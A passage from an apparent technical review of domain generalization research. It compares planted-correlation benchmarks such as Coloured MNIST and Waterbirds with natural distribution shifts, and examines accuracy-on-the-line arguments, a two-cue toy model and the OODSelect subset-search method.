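*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) allows a direct comparison between planted and natural shifts. It introduced DomainBed and used it to test ERM and eight other methods on seven datasets, training 45,900 networks. Two of the datasets are synthetic. One is Coloured MNIST, which has a planted correlation, and the other is a set of rotated digits. The remaining five contain unedited images from several sources, such as camera traps at different locations, or photographs alongside cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained on all but one source and tested on the one left out.

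Averaged over the seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one point. The ERM baseline was stronger than those in earlier studies, with a larger pretrained network, image augmentation and careful tuning.

The results on Coloured MNIST depended on how the researchers chose each method's settings. When they used held-out data from the training sources, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. When they held out one training source at a time, scores ranged from 29.0% to 42.6%, with ERM at 34.2%. All nine methods scored highest when they used data from the test source, which a developer facing an unknown shift would not have. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every source, reached 70.2% this way, against 58.5% for ERM.

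The next table shows gains over ERM with that favourable choice of settings. The natural column averages the five datasets of unedited images.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Natural datasets |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | +11.7 | −2.1 |
| MMD | +4.9 | −0.3 |
| C-DANN | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| Group DRO | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| MLDG | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Mixup | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| DANN | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| CORAL | −0.9 | +0.3 |

All four methods in the table that beat ERM on Coloured MNIST did worse than ERM on the natural datasets, though Group DRO did worse only because of its results on DomainNet. Across all nine methods, including ERM, the correlation between the two scores is −0.78. Without IRM it is −0.51, which is too uncertain with eight methods to distinguish from zero. These results suggest that success on Coloured MNIST did not predict success on natural data, but they are too weak to show that it predicted failure.

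Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in hospital data. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, they compared ERM with seven other methods on intensive-care records and chest X-rays, first using the real differences between hospitals and then adding artificial shifts to the same data.

On X-rays from a hospital outside the United States, no method consistently beat ERM. CORAL was better than ERM at detecting pneumonia (AUROC 0.756 against 0.718) but slightly worse at recognizing eight conditions at once (0.855 against 0.862). AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

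Zhang and colleagues created one artificial shift by giving the models an extra input, a copy of the correct answer with some entries flipped. In the strongest version, about 10% of the entries were wrong in training and 90% at test time. ERM's AUROC fell to 0.305, and the best method, IGA, reached 0.400. Both are worse than chance, and ERM without the extra input scored 0.879. IGA's lead over ERM shrank to 0.032 when about 30% of the training entries were wrong, and almost vanished when half were wrong.

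IGA did best against the strongest planted cue but was among the worst methods on the real hospital's X-rays. It scored 0.639 there against ERM's 0.718 for pneumonia, and 0.794 against 0.862 for the eight conditions.

Another of their artificial shifts is closer to how spurious correlations arise in practice. They dropped some patients from the data, rather than adding an input, so that pneumonia or death in hospital was more common in one gender than the other during training. No method consistently beat ERM there either. This suggests that the gains depend on how the correlation enters the data as well as on its strength.

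### Evidence that gains do carry over

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, were more optimistic than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on four synthetic datasets and two real ones, the Camelyon17 tissue slides and the iWildCam photographs. Pretraining and augmentation often brought large gains over ERM. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because DomainBed's ERM baseline already included pretraining and augmentation on its natural datasets.

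Wiles and colleagues also distinguished spurious correlations from two other kinds of shift. Under low-data drift, some values of an attribute are rare in training, such as a colour that appears in few training images. Under unseen data shift, some values are missing from training, as when a model is used at a new hospital. The best method varied across datasets and shifts, and the researchers found no easy way to choose one in advance.

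OoD-Bench, by Ye and colleagues (2022), makes a related distinction between correlation shift, where the link between cue and label changes, and diversity shift, where the test data contain features absent from training. By this classification, Coloured MNIST and the camera-trap photographs test different kinds of shift, and a method could do well on one without helping on the other. According to Jeon and colleagues, the paper's main result is that most methods for out-of-distribution generalization remain vulnerable to spurious correlations.

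The strongest evidence that gains carry over comes from Jeon and colleagues (2025), who found that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with others. They created shifts in five controlled datasets by choosing which images to train on, so that, for example, hair colour correlated with gender. They also tested the same methods on tissue slides, satellite images and camera-trap photographs. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a plain ResNet-18.

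| Type of method | Controlled, no pretraining | Real, no pretraining | Controlled, pretrained | Real, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image augmentation | +7.4 | −2.7 | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| De-biasing (aimed at shortcuts) | +2.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 | −0.1 |
| Worst-case training, such as group DRO | −0.8 | −9.6 | −3.1 | +1.6 |
| Invariance methods, such as IRM | −1.9 | −6.3 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

Without pretraining, the de-biasing methods and augmentation helped on the controlled datasets but hurt on the real ones. With pretraining, augmentation helped on both kinds of dataset, and AutoAugment was the best method on both.

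Jeon and colleagues applied 16 methods to ResNet-18. Across these methods, the correlation between average accuracy on the controlled datasets and average accuracy on the real ones is 0.64 with pretraining and 0.45 without. With so few methods, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.2 to 0.9 with pretraining and from just below zero to 0.8 without. Controlled tests therefore seem somewhat predictive of which methods work on real data. But these averages cover seven kinds and combinations of shift, so they are broader than a score on a single planted correlation.

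Pretraining also raised scores on datasets that otherwise disagree. In *Change is Hard*, a vision transformer (a type of neural network) trained with ERM improved on both Waterbirds and NICO++ as the pretraining collection grew:

| Pretraining data | Waterbirds | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-21K (about 21,000 classes) | 69.9% | 48.0% |
| SWAG (a much larger web collection) | 82.7% | 50.0% |

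More data is not always enough. The same type of network reached only 39.6% on Waterbirds after CLIP-style pretraining on two billion captioned web images.

### Why planted cues are easier to remove

Networks trained on Waterbirds usually learn to recognize both the birds and the backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM and found a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test images. When they put the test birds on plain grey backgrounds, it rose to 93.7%. The network had the information it needed, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

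This explains how DFR can work so well while replacing only the final layer. The new layer is trained on images in which the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so it puts more weight on features of the bird. In the DFR experiments, retraining the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

The same repair can't help if the network never learned the features it needs. Yang and colleagues tested this by balancing the data used to train the final layer and measuring the effect on datasets with different kinds of shift:

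| Main problem in the dataset | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 |
| Some classes are rare | +11.9 |
| Some attribute values are rare | 0.0 |
| Some attribute values are missing from training | −0.4 |

Many natural shifts belong in the last row because they involve a new hospital or camera location that is missing from the training data. Balancing can give rare examples, such as waterbirds on land, more weight in training, but it can't add images from a hospital that isn't in the data. A method could also remove a shortcut without improving results on a natural test set where the cue still predicts the correct label.

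A theoretical paper, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests another explanation that applies to methods such as IRM, which compare several sources of training data. The paper describes each example by d numbers. A few combinations of these numbers, k of them, predict the label the same way in every source, and the rest are spurious. The task is to find the stable combinations by comparing sources.

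The difficulty depends on how much the spurious features differ from one source to another, a quantity they call γ. In one version of their model, the number of examples needed from each source is proportional to

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where |ℰ| is the number of sources. Doubling the number of sources halves the examples needed from each, but doubling the differences between sources cuts them to a quarter. A few very different sources can therefore be worth more than many similar ones. If the spurious features don't differ between sources at all, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable ones.

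This could explain why methods win on planted benchmarks, though Zhou and colleagues do not present it that way. Benchmark builders usually plant one simple cue and can vary its correlation with the label between sources as much as they like. Hospitals or cameras may differ slightly in many ways at once, and may all share the same misleading cues.

The clinical experiments support part of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues planted a cue whose correlation with the label differed between training regions. When they doubled those differences, AUROC in the test region rose from 0.388 to 0.556 for ERM and from 0.418 to 0.655 for a method called RVP, so RVP's lead grew from 0.030 to 0.099.

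Zhou and colleagues also constructed problems in which the stable features are identifiable but hard to compute. An exhaustive search would find these features from a manageable number of examples, but no fast algorithm could if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. This worst-case result doesn't show that real photographs pose such problems.

### Results on the ImageNet variants

Few published experiments apply the same mitigation method to both a planted-correlation benchmark and the ImageNet variants. The most useful evidence comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who applied last-layer retraining to both Waterbirds and ImageNet networks.

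Because they had no ImageNet group labels to balance, they retrained the final layer on images with altered cues. To reduce reliance on texture, they used a mixture of ordinary and stylized ImageNet pictures:

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Only the final layer retrained on the mixture | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
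| Whole network trained on the mixture | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

Retraining only the final layer gained 3.4 points on ImageNet-R, nearly as much as training the whole network on the same mixture. A normally trained network apparently already has most of the features that help it recognize paintings and other renditions. On ImageNet-C, retraining the final layer gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the whole network, so robustness to distortions seems to require changes to earlier layers.

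The gain on ImageNet-R was much smaller than the 18-point gain on Waterbirds, and it did not appear in every network. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the final layer of a vision transformer in the same way, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 49.7% to 52%, but accuracy on ImageNet-R hardly changed.

Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained final layers on ImageNet-9 pictures with random backgrounds. On images with mismatched backgrounds, the ResNet-50 gave the background's class instead of the object's 14.8% of the time before retraining and 11.2% after. On ImageNet-R pictures from the same nine classes, accuracy improved slightly for the ResNet-50 and not at all for the transformer. They suggest that relying less on backgrounds helps little there because renditions differ from photographs mainly in other ways.

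Photographs of objects in unusual places would be a fairer test of background reliance. ImageNet-A contains some, and *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) used it to evaluate a method for reducing texture bias, treating better accuracy there as an "indirect signal" that a model relies on more than shortcuts. The signal is indirect because models misclassify ImageNet-A images for many reasons, so a model can improve on it just by becoming more accurate in general.

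Each of these studies centres on one method, so they can't show whether the ranking of methods on Waterbirds predicts their ranking on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. Testing this would require applying a dozen or more methods to the same network and measuring each method's gain over ERM on both kinds of test.

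## If models rely on shortcuts, why do more accurate models still do better under shift?

Even a well-matched comparison of mitigation methods could find no link between synthetic and natural scores if shortcuts rarely reduce accuracy on the natural test sets. On most natural benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. If models differ in how heavily they use shortcuts, we should see the opposite, because using a cue that matches the label raises ID accuracy but should lower OOD accuracy when the cue no longer matches.

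In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found none where higher ID accuracy systematically went with lower OOD accuracy. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 versions of nine networks pretrained on ImageNet, using drawings, camera-trap photographs, tissue slides and other images. The tendency for OOD accuracy to rise with ID accuracy was less universal than earlier work suggested. On some pairs, networks with nearly the same ID accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy. On others, every network failed under shift, or the two accuracies were unrelated.

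Either harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, or natural-shift benchmarks leave shortcut cues intact and so do not test whether models rely on them. A small calculation shows how the second could happen.

### A classifier with two cues

Suppose a classifier predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from two numbers, a core cue c (such as the shape of a bird) and a spurious cue s (such as the background). In training, each cue equals y plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the sign of c cos θ + s sin θ. At θ = 0° it ignores the spurious cue, and at 45° it weights the two cues equally, which gives the highest ID accuracy.

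Now let a shift change the mean of the spurious cue from y to my. The weighted sum has mean y(cos θ + m sin θ), and its standard deviation is still 1 because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. As in the Gaussian model behind accuracy on the line, the accuracies are

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}=\Phi(\cos\theta+\sin\theta),\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}=\Phi(\cos\theta+m\sin\theta)$$

| Weighting | ID accuracy | OOD, cue halved (m = 0.5) | OOD, cue uninformative (m = 0) | OOD, cue reversed (m = −1) |
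|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0° | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| θ = 20° | 90.0% | 86.7% | 82.6% | 72.5% |
| θ = 45° | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When the cue is reversed, the classifiers that were more accurate before the shift do worse than the others after it, as expected. This pattern does not appear when the cue is halved, because a weakened cue still favours the right label, so both classifiers that use it beat the one that ignores it.

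Relying slightly on the spurious cue improves accuracy under shift whenever m is above zero. Equal weighting, which gives the best ID accuracy, still beats ignoring the cue when (1 + m)/√2 > 1, or when m is above about 0.41. The cue can therefore lose more than half its strength before equal weighting does worse than ignoring it.

A spurious cue can also reduce accuracy by becoming noisier, even if its mean stays the same. If the cue's noise triples, the equally weighted classifier's accuracy drops from 92.1% to 73.6%, below the 84.1% of the classifier that ignores the cue.

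The line can rise even when the cue reverses, if the models differ in something other than their reliance on it. Suppose every model uses θ = 20°, but better models read both cues with less noise:

| Noise in both cues | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, cue reversed | OOD accuracy of a model that ignores the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.9% | 61.7% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 97.7% |

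These models lie on a perfectly straight rising line on the probit scale, yet the shortcut lowers each model's accuracy by 7 to 12 points. So a rising line alone is weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

ERM often gives the best OOD accuracy on popular benchmarks, although it should pick up whatever spurious correlations the data contain. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because many of these benchmarks don't shift any spurious correlation enough to matter, so removing a shortcut can't help there.

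They call such a benchmark misspecified. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies the term to cases where models that use every correlation in the training data still generalize well. In the two-cue example, this describes a test with m = 0.5, where the classifier with the best ID accuracy still gains from the background, but not a test with m = −1.

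Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift can reliably measure a model's reliance on spurious correlations. When those conditions hold, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Anyone with a pool of trained models can check this by plotting the two accuracies. They ran this check on datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and most of the leading benchmarks failed because they showed a strong positive correlation, known as accuracy on the line. They also examined CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models must classify as toxic or not, and found, according to Stanford HAI, that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well.

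Weak correlations between synthetic scores and natural robustness are hard to interpret if the natural shift leaves the shortcut intact. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection process, so its photographs presumably show objects in much the same surroundings. Even a perfect measure of background reliance could not then predict which models lose accuracy on ImageNetV2, because the background would mislead none of them. A weak correlation might therefore mean that the synthetic test measures nothing useful, or that ImageNetV2 does not change the cue that the test measures reliance on.

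Results on Coloured MNIST depend heavily on the direction of the shift. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth group of images to the usual three. When the correlation between colour and label in the new group was +70%, the standard methods' worst result stayed far from their median. When it was −80%, the two were much closer, because the methods could then learn from images in which colour had the opposite relationship to the label.

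Averaging over the groups would partly hide the failure, since using colour helps in two of the original three. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that averages over many datasets can likewise hide the few that test for shortcuts. They advise researchers to favour benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to look at each dataset's results separately.

Their check can fail because models that all rely on a cue equally can produce a rising line even when the shift reverses the cue, as in the second table above. Concluding from a rising line that a benchmark is misspecified therefore requires a pool of models that differ in how much they rely on the cue. Most published pools consist of networks trained to be as accurate as possible on similar data, so their reliance may not differ much.

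### Falling lines in real data

A narrow choice of models could also explain why earlier studies did not find out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rose. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) made this argument against Wenzel and colleagues in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They relied mainly on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides. Of the natural shifts Miller and colleagues had studied, it showed the weakest correlation between the two accuracies.

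They took ten networks that differed only in their training seed, kept the rest of each network fixed, and retrained its final layer by ordinary ERM. They did this with ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy did worse on slides from the new hospital. Most of this pattern came from the number of passes, and the retraining seed made little difference.

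These classifiers covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy, so Teney and colleagues widened the range deliberately. They trained 24 final layers at a time and added a penalty for similarity between them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here h is the list of features that the fixed network computes from image x, and gᵢ is the i-th classifier's score for its predicted answer. The gradient ∇ₕgᵢ shows which features most affect that score. The product of two gradients is large when two classifiers depend on the same features, so the penalty pushes them towards different features. λ, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty.

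In the wider set, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. The halved cue in the two-cue example shows the same pattern, with OOD accuracy going from 84.1% to 86.7% and then to 85.6% as reliance increases.

Teney and colleagues then showed how easily a study could miss the pattern. When they kept only the ERM classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends vanished because the differences between networks hid the trend within each one. The points instead formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, one of the patterns that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

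Choosing models by their ID accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards the models that would reveal a trade-off. Teney and colleagues give the example of a benchmark whose makers tuned every method for ID accuracy and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The methods all reached 98–99% ID accuracy, and a correlation would have been very hard to detect in such a narrow range.

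For their other five datasets, they used well-known training methods without the similarity penalty, and recorded both accuracies after every pass through the data:

| Dataset | OOD test | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Abstracts of research papers from another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Worst group of bird and background | Falling |
| CivilComments | Worst group of online comments | Clear trade-off when the whole network was fine-tuned, minimal when only the final layer was trained |
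| WildTime-Yearbook | School portraits from another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Hospital records from another period | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues report inverse patterns "to different extent" in four of their five datasets, but this count overstates the evidence for such patterns under natural image shifts. Waterbirds is a planted-correlation benchmark, two of the datasets contain text, and the trade-off on the yearbook portraits is small. Camelyon17 is the only clear case among natural image shifts, and the pattern there is most obvious in classifiers that were deliberately made to differ from one another. Ordinary classifiers show it too, but over a much narrower range.

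Still, one case is enough to refute the idea that higher ID accuracy always helps. Teney and colleagues do not say how common such cases are and consider this hard to estimate. They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. When the shift is small, as with ImageNetV2, accuracy under shift rises with ID accuracy. When it is larger, this trend may break down or reverse, and under an extreme shift no model transfers. They describe this ordering as informal, and the two-cue example is one reason to treat it with caution. Making the core cue much noisier would be a large shift, but it would make the background more useful to models, so the relationship between cue and label matters as well as the size of the shift.

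Wenzel and colleagues advise practitioners who want robustness to focus on ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues reply that ID accuracy can keep rising after OOD accuracy has begun to fall, so a developer who tracks only ID accuracy would train the model for too long.

Both groups nevertheless favour testing on more than one source of data. In the large study, accuracy on other OOD datasets best predicted accuracy on the OOD dataset of interest, and it added considerable information beyond ID accuracy. Accuracy on artificially distorted images added much less. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain many scores, distorted images behaved almost like ordinary ID images and hardly captured a component that the OOD scores shared. Distorted images were somewhat more informative for networks trained on artificial pictures, such as sketches and simulated scenes,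 and tested on real ones than for networks trained on real pictures and tested on artificial ones.

### How wrong labels can reverse the line

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the falling line to a combination of mislabelled training data and features that are irrelevant to the task (nuisance features). If a picture of a tunnel is labelled as a wind farm, no genuine feature can explain the label. A network that fits every training label has to memorize such mistakes, and it does this by putting weight on nuisance features. Those weights may do little harm on ordinary test images, but they can cause errors when a shift changes the nuisance features.

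The researchers tested this on the FMoW satellite photographs. They selected images so that the type of object matched the region of the world 90% of the time, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. They then fine-tuned about 400 networks of different sizes and tested them on images from a later period.

| Training data and procedure | Relationship between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
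| Spurious correlation, clean labels | Positive |
| Spurious correlation, wrong labels, all memorized | Negative |
| Spurious correlation, wrong labels, not all memorized | Positive but weaker |
| Wrong labels, no spurious correlation | Close to zero |

Neither a spurious correlation nor wrong labels alone reversed the line. Stopping training early or restricting the network more strongly also kept its slope positive (third row). Coloured MNIST gave a similar result. When the link between colour and digit changed, the more accurate networks did better if few labels were wrong, but worse if many were.

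Sanyal and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error under shift for a linear classifier. It applies under three conditions. The classifier must put noticeable weight on k nuisance features, with each weight between τ and M in size. The shift must tend to push those features against the classifier's weights, by an average amount γ. And the classifier's original answer must not be too confident, so that the combined push can overturn it. If the shift in each nuisance feature varies independently with a spread of σ, a correct answer then becomes wrong with probability at least

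$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

where C is the classifier's largest margin, the amount by which its score clears the decision threshold.

Many small weights can therefore add up to a large error. Suppose each nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1, the average push is 0.25, the spread is 0.5 and the largest margin is 1. The bound then guarantees that at least 22% of shifts overturn a given correct answer when there are 50 nuisance features, and at least about 99% when there are 100.

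More training data does not always improve OOD accuracy. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, a larger training set raised ID accuracy whether or not some labels were wrong. When some were wrong, it lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorize and spread its weight over more of the irrelevant features.

This result depends on the direction of the shift, which limits how widely it applies. In their simulations, Sanyal and colleagues moved the irrelevant features in the direction opposite to each trained classifier's weights. They argue that a slight misalignment is enough for the bound to hold, but in their experiment the relationship was negative when the shift was within about 45° of the most harmful direction and became positive as the angle approached 90°. The random shifts behind the positive relationship in Miller and colleagues'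 work are close to 90° from that direction.

The satellite experiment is better evidence that the effect can occur without a shift designed against each model, because its test images are real photographs from a later period. But its training set had a planted correlation and a very high rate of wrong labels. It is unknown how often enough wrong labels, enough memorization and an unlucky shift occur together with ordinary datasets.

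### Does a spurious cue have to do harm on average?

The case against current benchmarks depends on the assumption that a proper test of shortcuts is one where they hurt performance. But if a cue helps on every natural test set collected so far, one could argue that it is useful and shouldn't be called spurious.

Evidence from tabular data partly supports this reply. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they picked out the features that influence the outcome and compared models trained on only those features with models trained on all available features. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both on the original population and on new ones, and they did not lose more accuracy when the population changed. Nastl and Hardt concluded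 that practitioners "might as well" train the best model they can on all the features.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that the result is unsurprising if some non-causal features stay reliable across populations, since a model should benefit from using them. It also points out that several of the causal features were unstable, meaning their relationship to the outcome changed between populations. On this view, the experiment showed that causal features are often not stable, but it did not settle whether stable features generalize better.

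Much of the dispute is about what "spurious" means. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a feature as spurious if its distribution among examples with a given label differs between training and test data, and core if that distribution stays the same. Under this definition, the halved cue in the two-cue example is spurious, even though using it raises OOD accuracy from 84.1% to 86.7%. Under a definition based on harm to OOD accuracy, the same cue is spurious at m = −1 but not at m = 0.5, although the model and its training data are the same in both cases.

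Developers may not be able to tell from unlabelled new data whether a cue has become harmful. In simulations, *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) compared a predictor that used only a stable variable with one that also used a spurious variable. Including the spurious variable gave smaller errors when the shift affected another part of the system, but larger errors when a large shift affected the spurious variable itself. Both shifts changed the inputs in the same way, so the paper's method for choosing between the predictors could not distinguish the shifts, and its error fell between those of the two predictors.

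Wenzel and colleagues raise a different objection. They accept that there may be trade-offs between ID and OOD accuracy, but suspect that these are uncommon in test sets not chosen adversarially, and they warn against drawing general conclusions from test sets built to make models fail. Keeping only benchmarks where OOD accuracy does not rise with ID accuracy comes close to such a selection. It favours shifts in which shortcuts reduce accuracy, so the remaining benchmarks could show which models rely on a shortcut but would greatly overstate how often it causes errors.

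The objection is strongest when the goal is high average accuracy. Stanford HAI describes a case where average accuracy can mislead, a 2019 study of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model relied on the tube. If most positive images came from treated patients, the model could do well on average and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

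The two-cue example illustrates how large such a minority could be. Suppose the spurious cue works as it did in training on most test images and reverses on the rest. The classifier at θ = 20° gets 90.0% of the first kind right and 72.5% of the second, so it beats the 84.1% of the classifier that ignores the cue as long as the cue reverses on fewer than about a third of the images. At θ = 45°, the limit is about 19%. A cue can therefore raise average accuracy on a natural test set and still cause a large share of the errors on one part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that a rising line can be an artefact of mixing such different images.

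## Can a good average score under natural shift hide shortcut failures?

Salaudeen and colleagues used OODSelect to test whether a good average score can hide shortcut failures. The method searches an OOD test set for a subset of images on which the models with the best ID accuracy do worst. They found such subsets in all six benchmarks they searched, and one covers about three quarters of a chest X-ray test set. But the method searches for the pattern it reports, and wrong labels could produce that pattern without any shortcut.

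### How the search works

The researchers train hundreds or thousands of models on the ID data, varying the architecture, pretraining and training settings. They measure each model's ID accuracy and record its OOD results in a table Z, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i classifies OOD image j correctly and 0 otherwise.

Next they fix the number of images to select, S, and give each image a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. Model i's accuracy on the selection is then

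$$\text{acc}^{s}_i=\frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

and the search adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\text{corr}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{s})+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the Pearson correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selection, computed across models on the probit scale. The second is a penalty of strength λ that keeps the total weight close to S. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method uses fractional weights, which gradient descent can improve in many small steps. Most weights end up near 0 or 1.

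The search uses 60% of the models. Another 20% serve to choose among its results, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

In Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, the models were trained on three locations and tested OOD on a fourth. The search selected, for example, pictures of bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. It left out pictures that resemble the training data, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight.

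Salaudeen and colleagues count a subset as on the inverse line if its correlation is −0.3 or lower. The table shows the largest such subset for each test set. PACS trains models on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tests them on sketches. VLCS combines four collections of object photographs.

| OOD test set | Classes | Models | Correlation, all data | Largest inverse subset (rounded) | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
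|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 1,800 | 0.86 | 75% | −0.60 or −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 710 | 0.98 | 50% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 2 | 944 | 0.80 | 40% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 5 | 4,200 | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 10 | 2,980 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 2 | 944 | 0.99 | 25% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| PACS | 7 | 2,804 | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

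The paper gives two values for the correlation on the X-ray subset, −0.60 in a plot and −0.46 in the detailed results. The correlation is much stronger on smaller selections, reaching −0.99 on 30,000 X-rays, or 42% of the test set.

The last column matters because a few unusual models can strongly affect a Pearson correlation but have little effect on a rank correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not explain their results, using the X-rays as an example. But the rank correlation is positive for PACS and hospital 5, so their downward-sloping lines at this subset size probably depend on a minority of the models.

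A large subset's line can also fall because of only a few of its images. Suppose every model gets the same 80 of 100 images right. A strong model also gets 15 of the others right, and a weak model gets the remaining 5, so they score 95% and 85%. If we drop 12 of the strong model's 15, the weak model gets 85 of the remaining 88 images right and the strong one gets 83. This subset covers 88% of the test set, but it has only five images that the weak model gets right and the strong one gets wrong.

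In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A model can be the worst on that subset as a whole without being the worst for most patients in it.

### What the controls exclude

Testing on held-out models guards against chance correlations. The X-ray search used about 1,080 models, and with that many, an image with no real connection to ID accuracy will typically still show a correlation of about 0.03. A search through 71,433 images could select thousands of these images, but the chance correlations would disappear on the 360 models not used in the selection.

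A random split of models still leaves similar ones, such as a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, on both sides. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the X-ray experiment with whole architecture families kept apart, for example selecting images with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. The correlation weakened but remained negative, so the subset does not merely capture a quirk of one family.

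Random subsets of more than a few hundred images kept a strong positive correlation, so testing on fewer images is not enough to reverse it. How much the images differ from the training data doesn't explain the reversal either, because the correlation was often positive among the images farthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP's internal features.

The control for difficulty is less conclusive. If the selected images were simply hard, the images that models most often get wrong should show the same negative correlation. Their correlation was mostly near zero, but that is almost guaranteed for small selections, because accuracy cannot vary when no model gets any of the images right. The correlation was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 hardest slides from hospital 5. OODSelect reached −0.98 and −0.87 at the same sizes, so difficulty may account for part of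 the effect but not all of it.

Salaudeen and colleagues describe the subsets as semantically coherent, meaning that the selected images have something recognizable in common, but the evidence for this is thin. The X-ray subset differed significantly from the full test set in sex, race, the presence of medical devices and "pleural other", a category for less common abnormalities of the lining around the lungs. The share with pleural other rose from 61% to 68%. But *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), which describes the dataset used as the OOD test, reports that finding in only 0.9% of studies. The percentages presumably cover only the reports that mention pleural other, which are far too few to explain a subset of 55,000 images.

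For datasets without patient records, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. One answer for PACS, whose test images are sketches, was "extreme weather conditions." The researchers found these descriptions inconsistent.

### Could wrong labels produce the same pattern?

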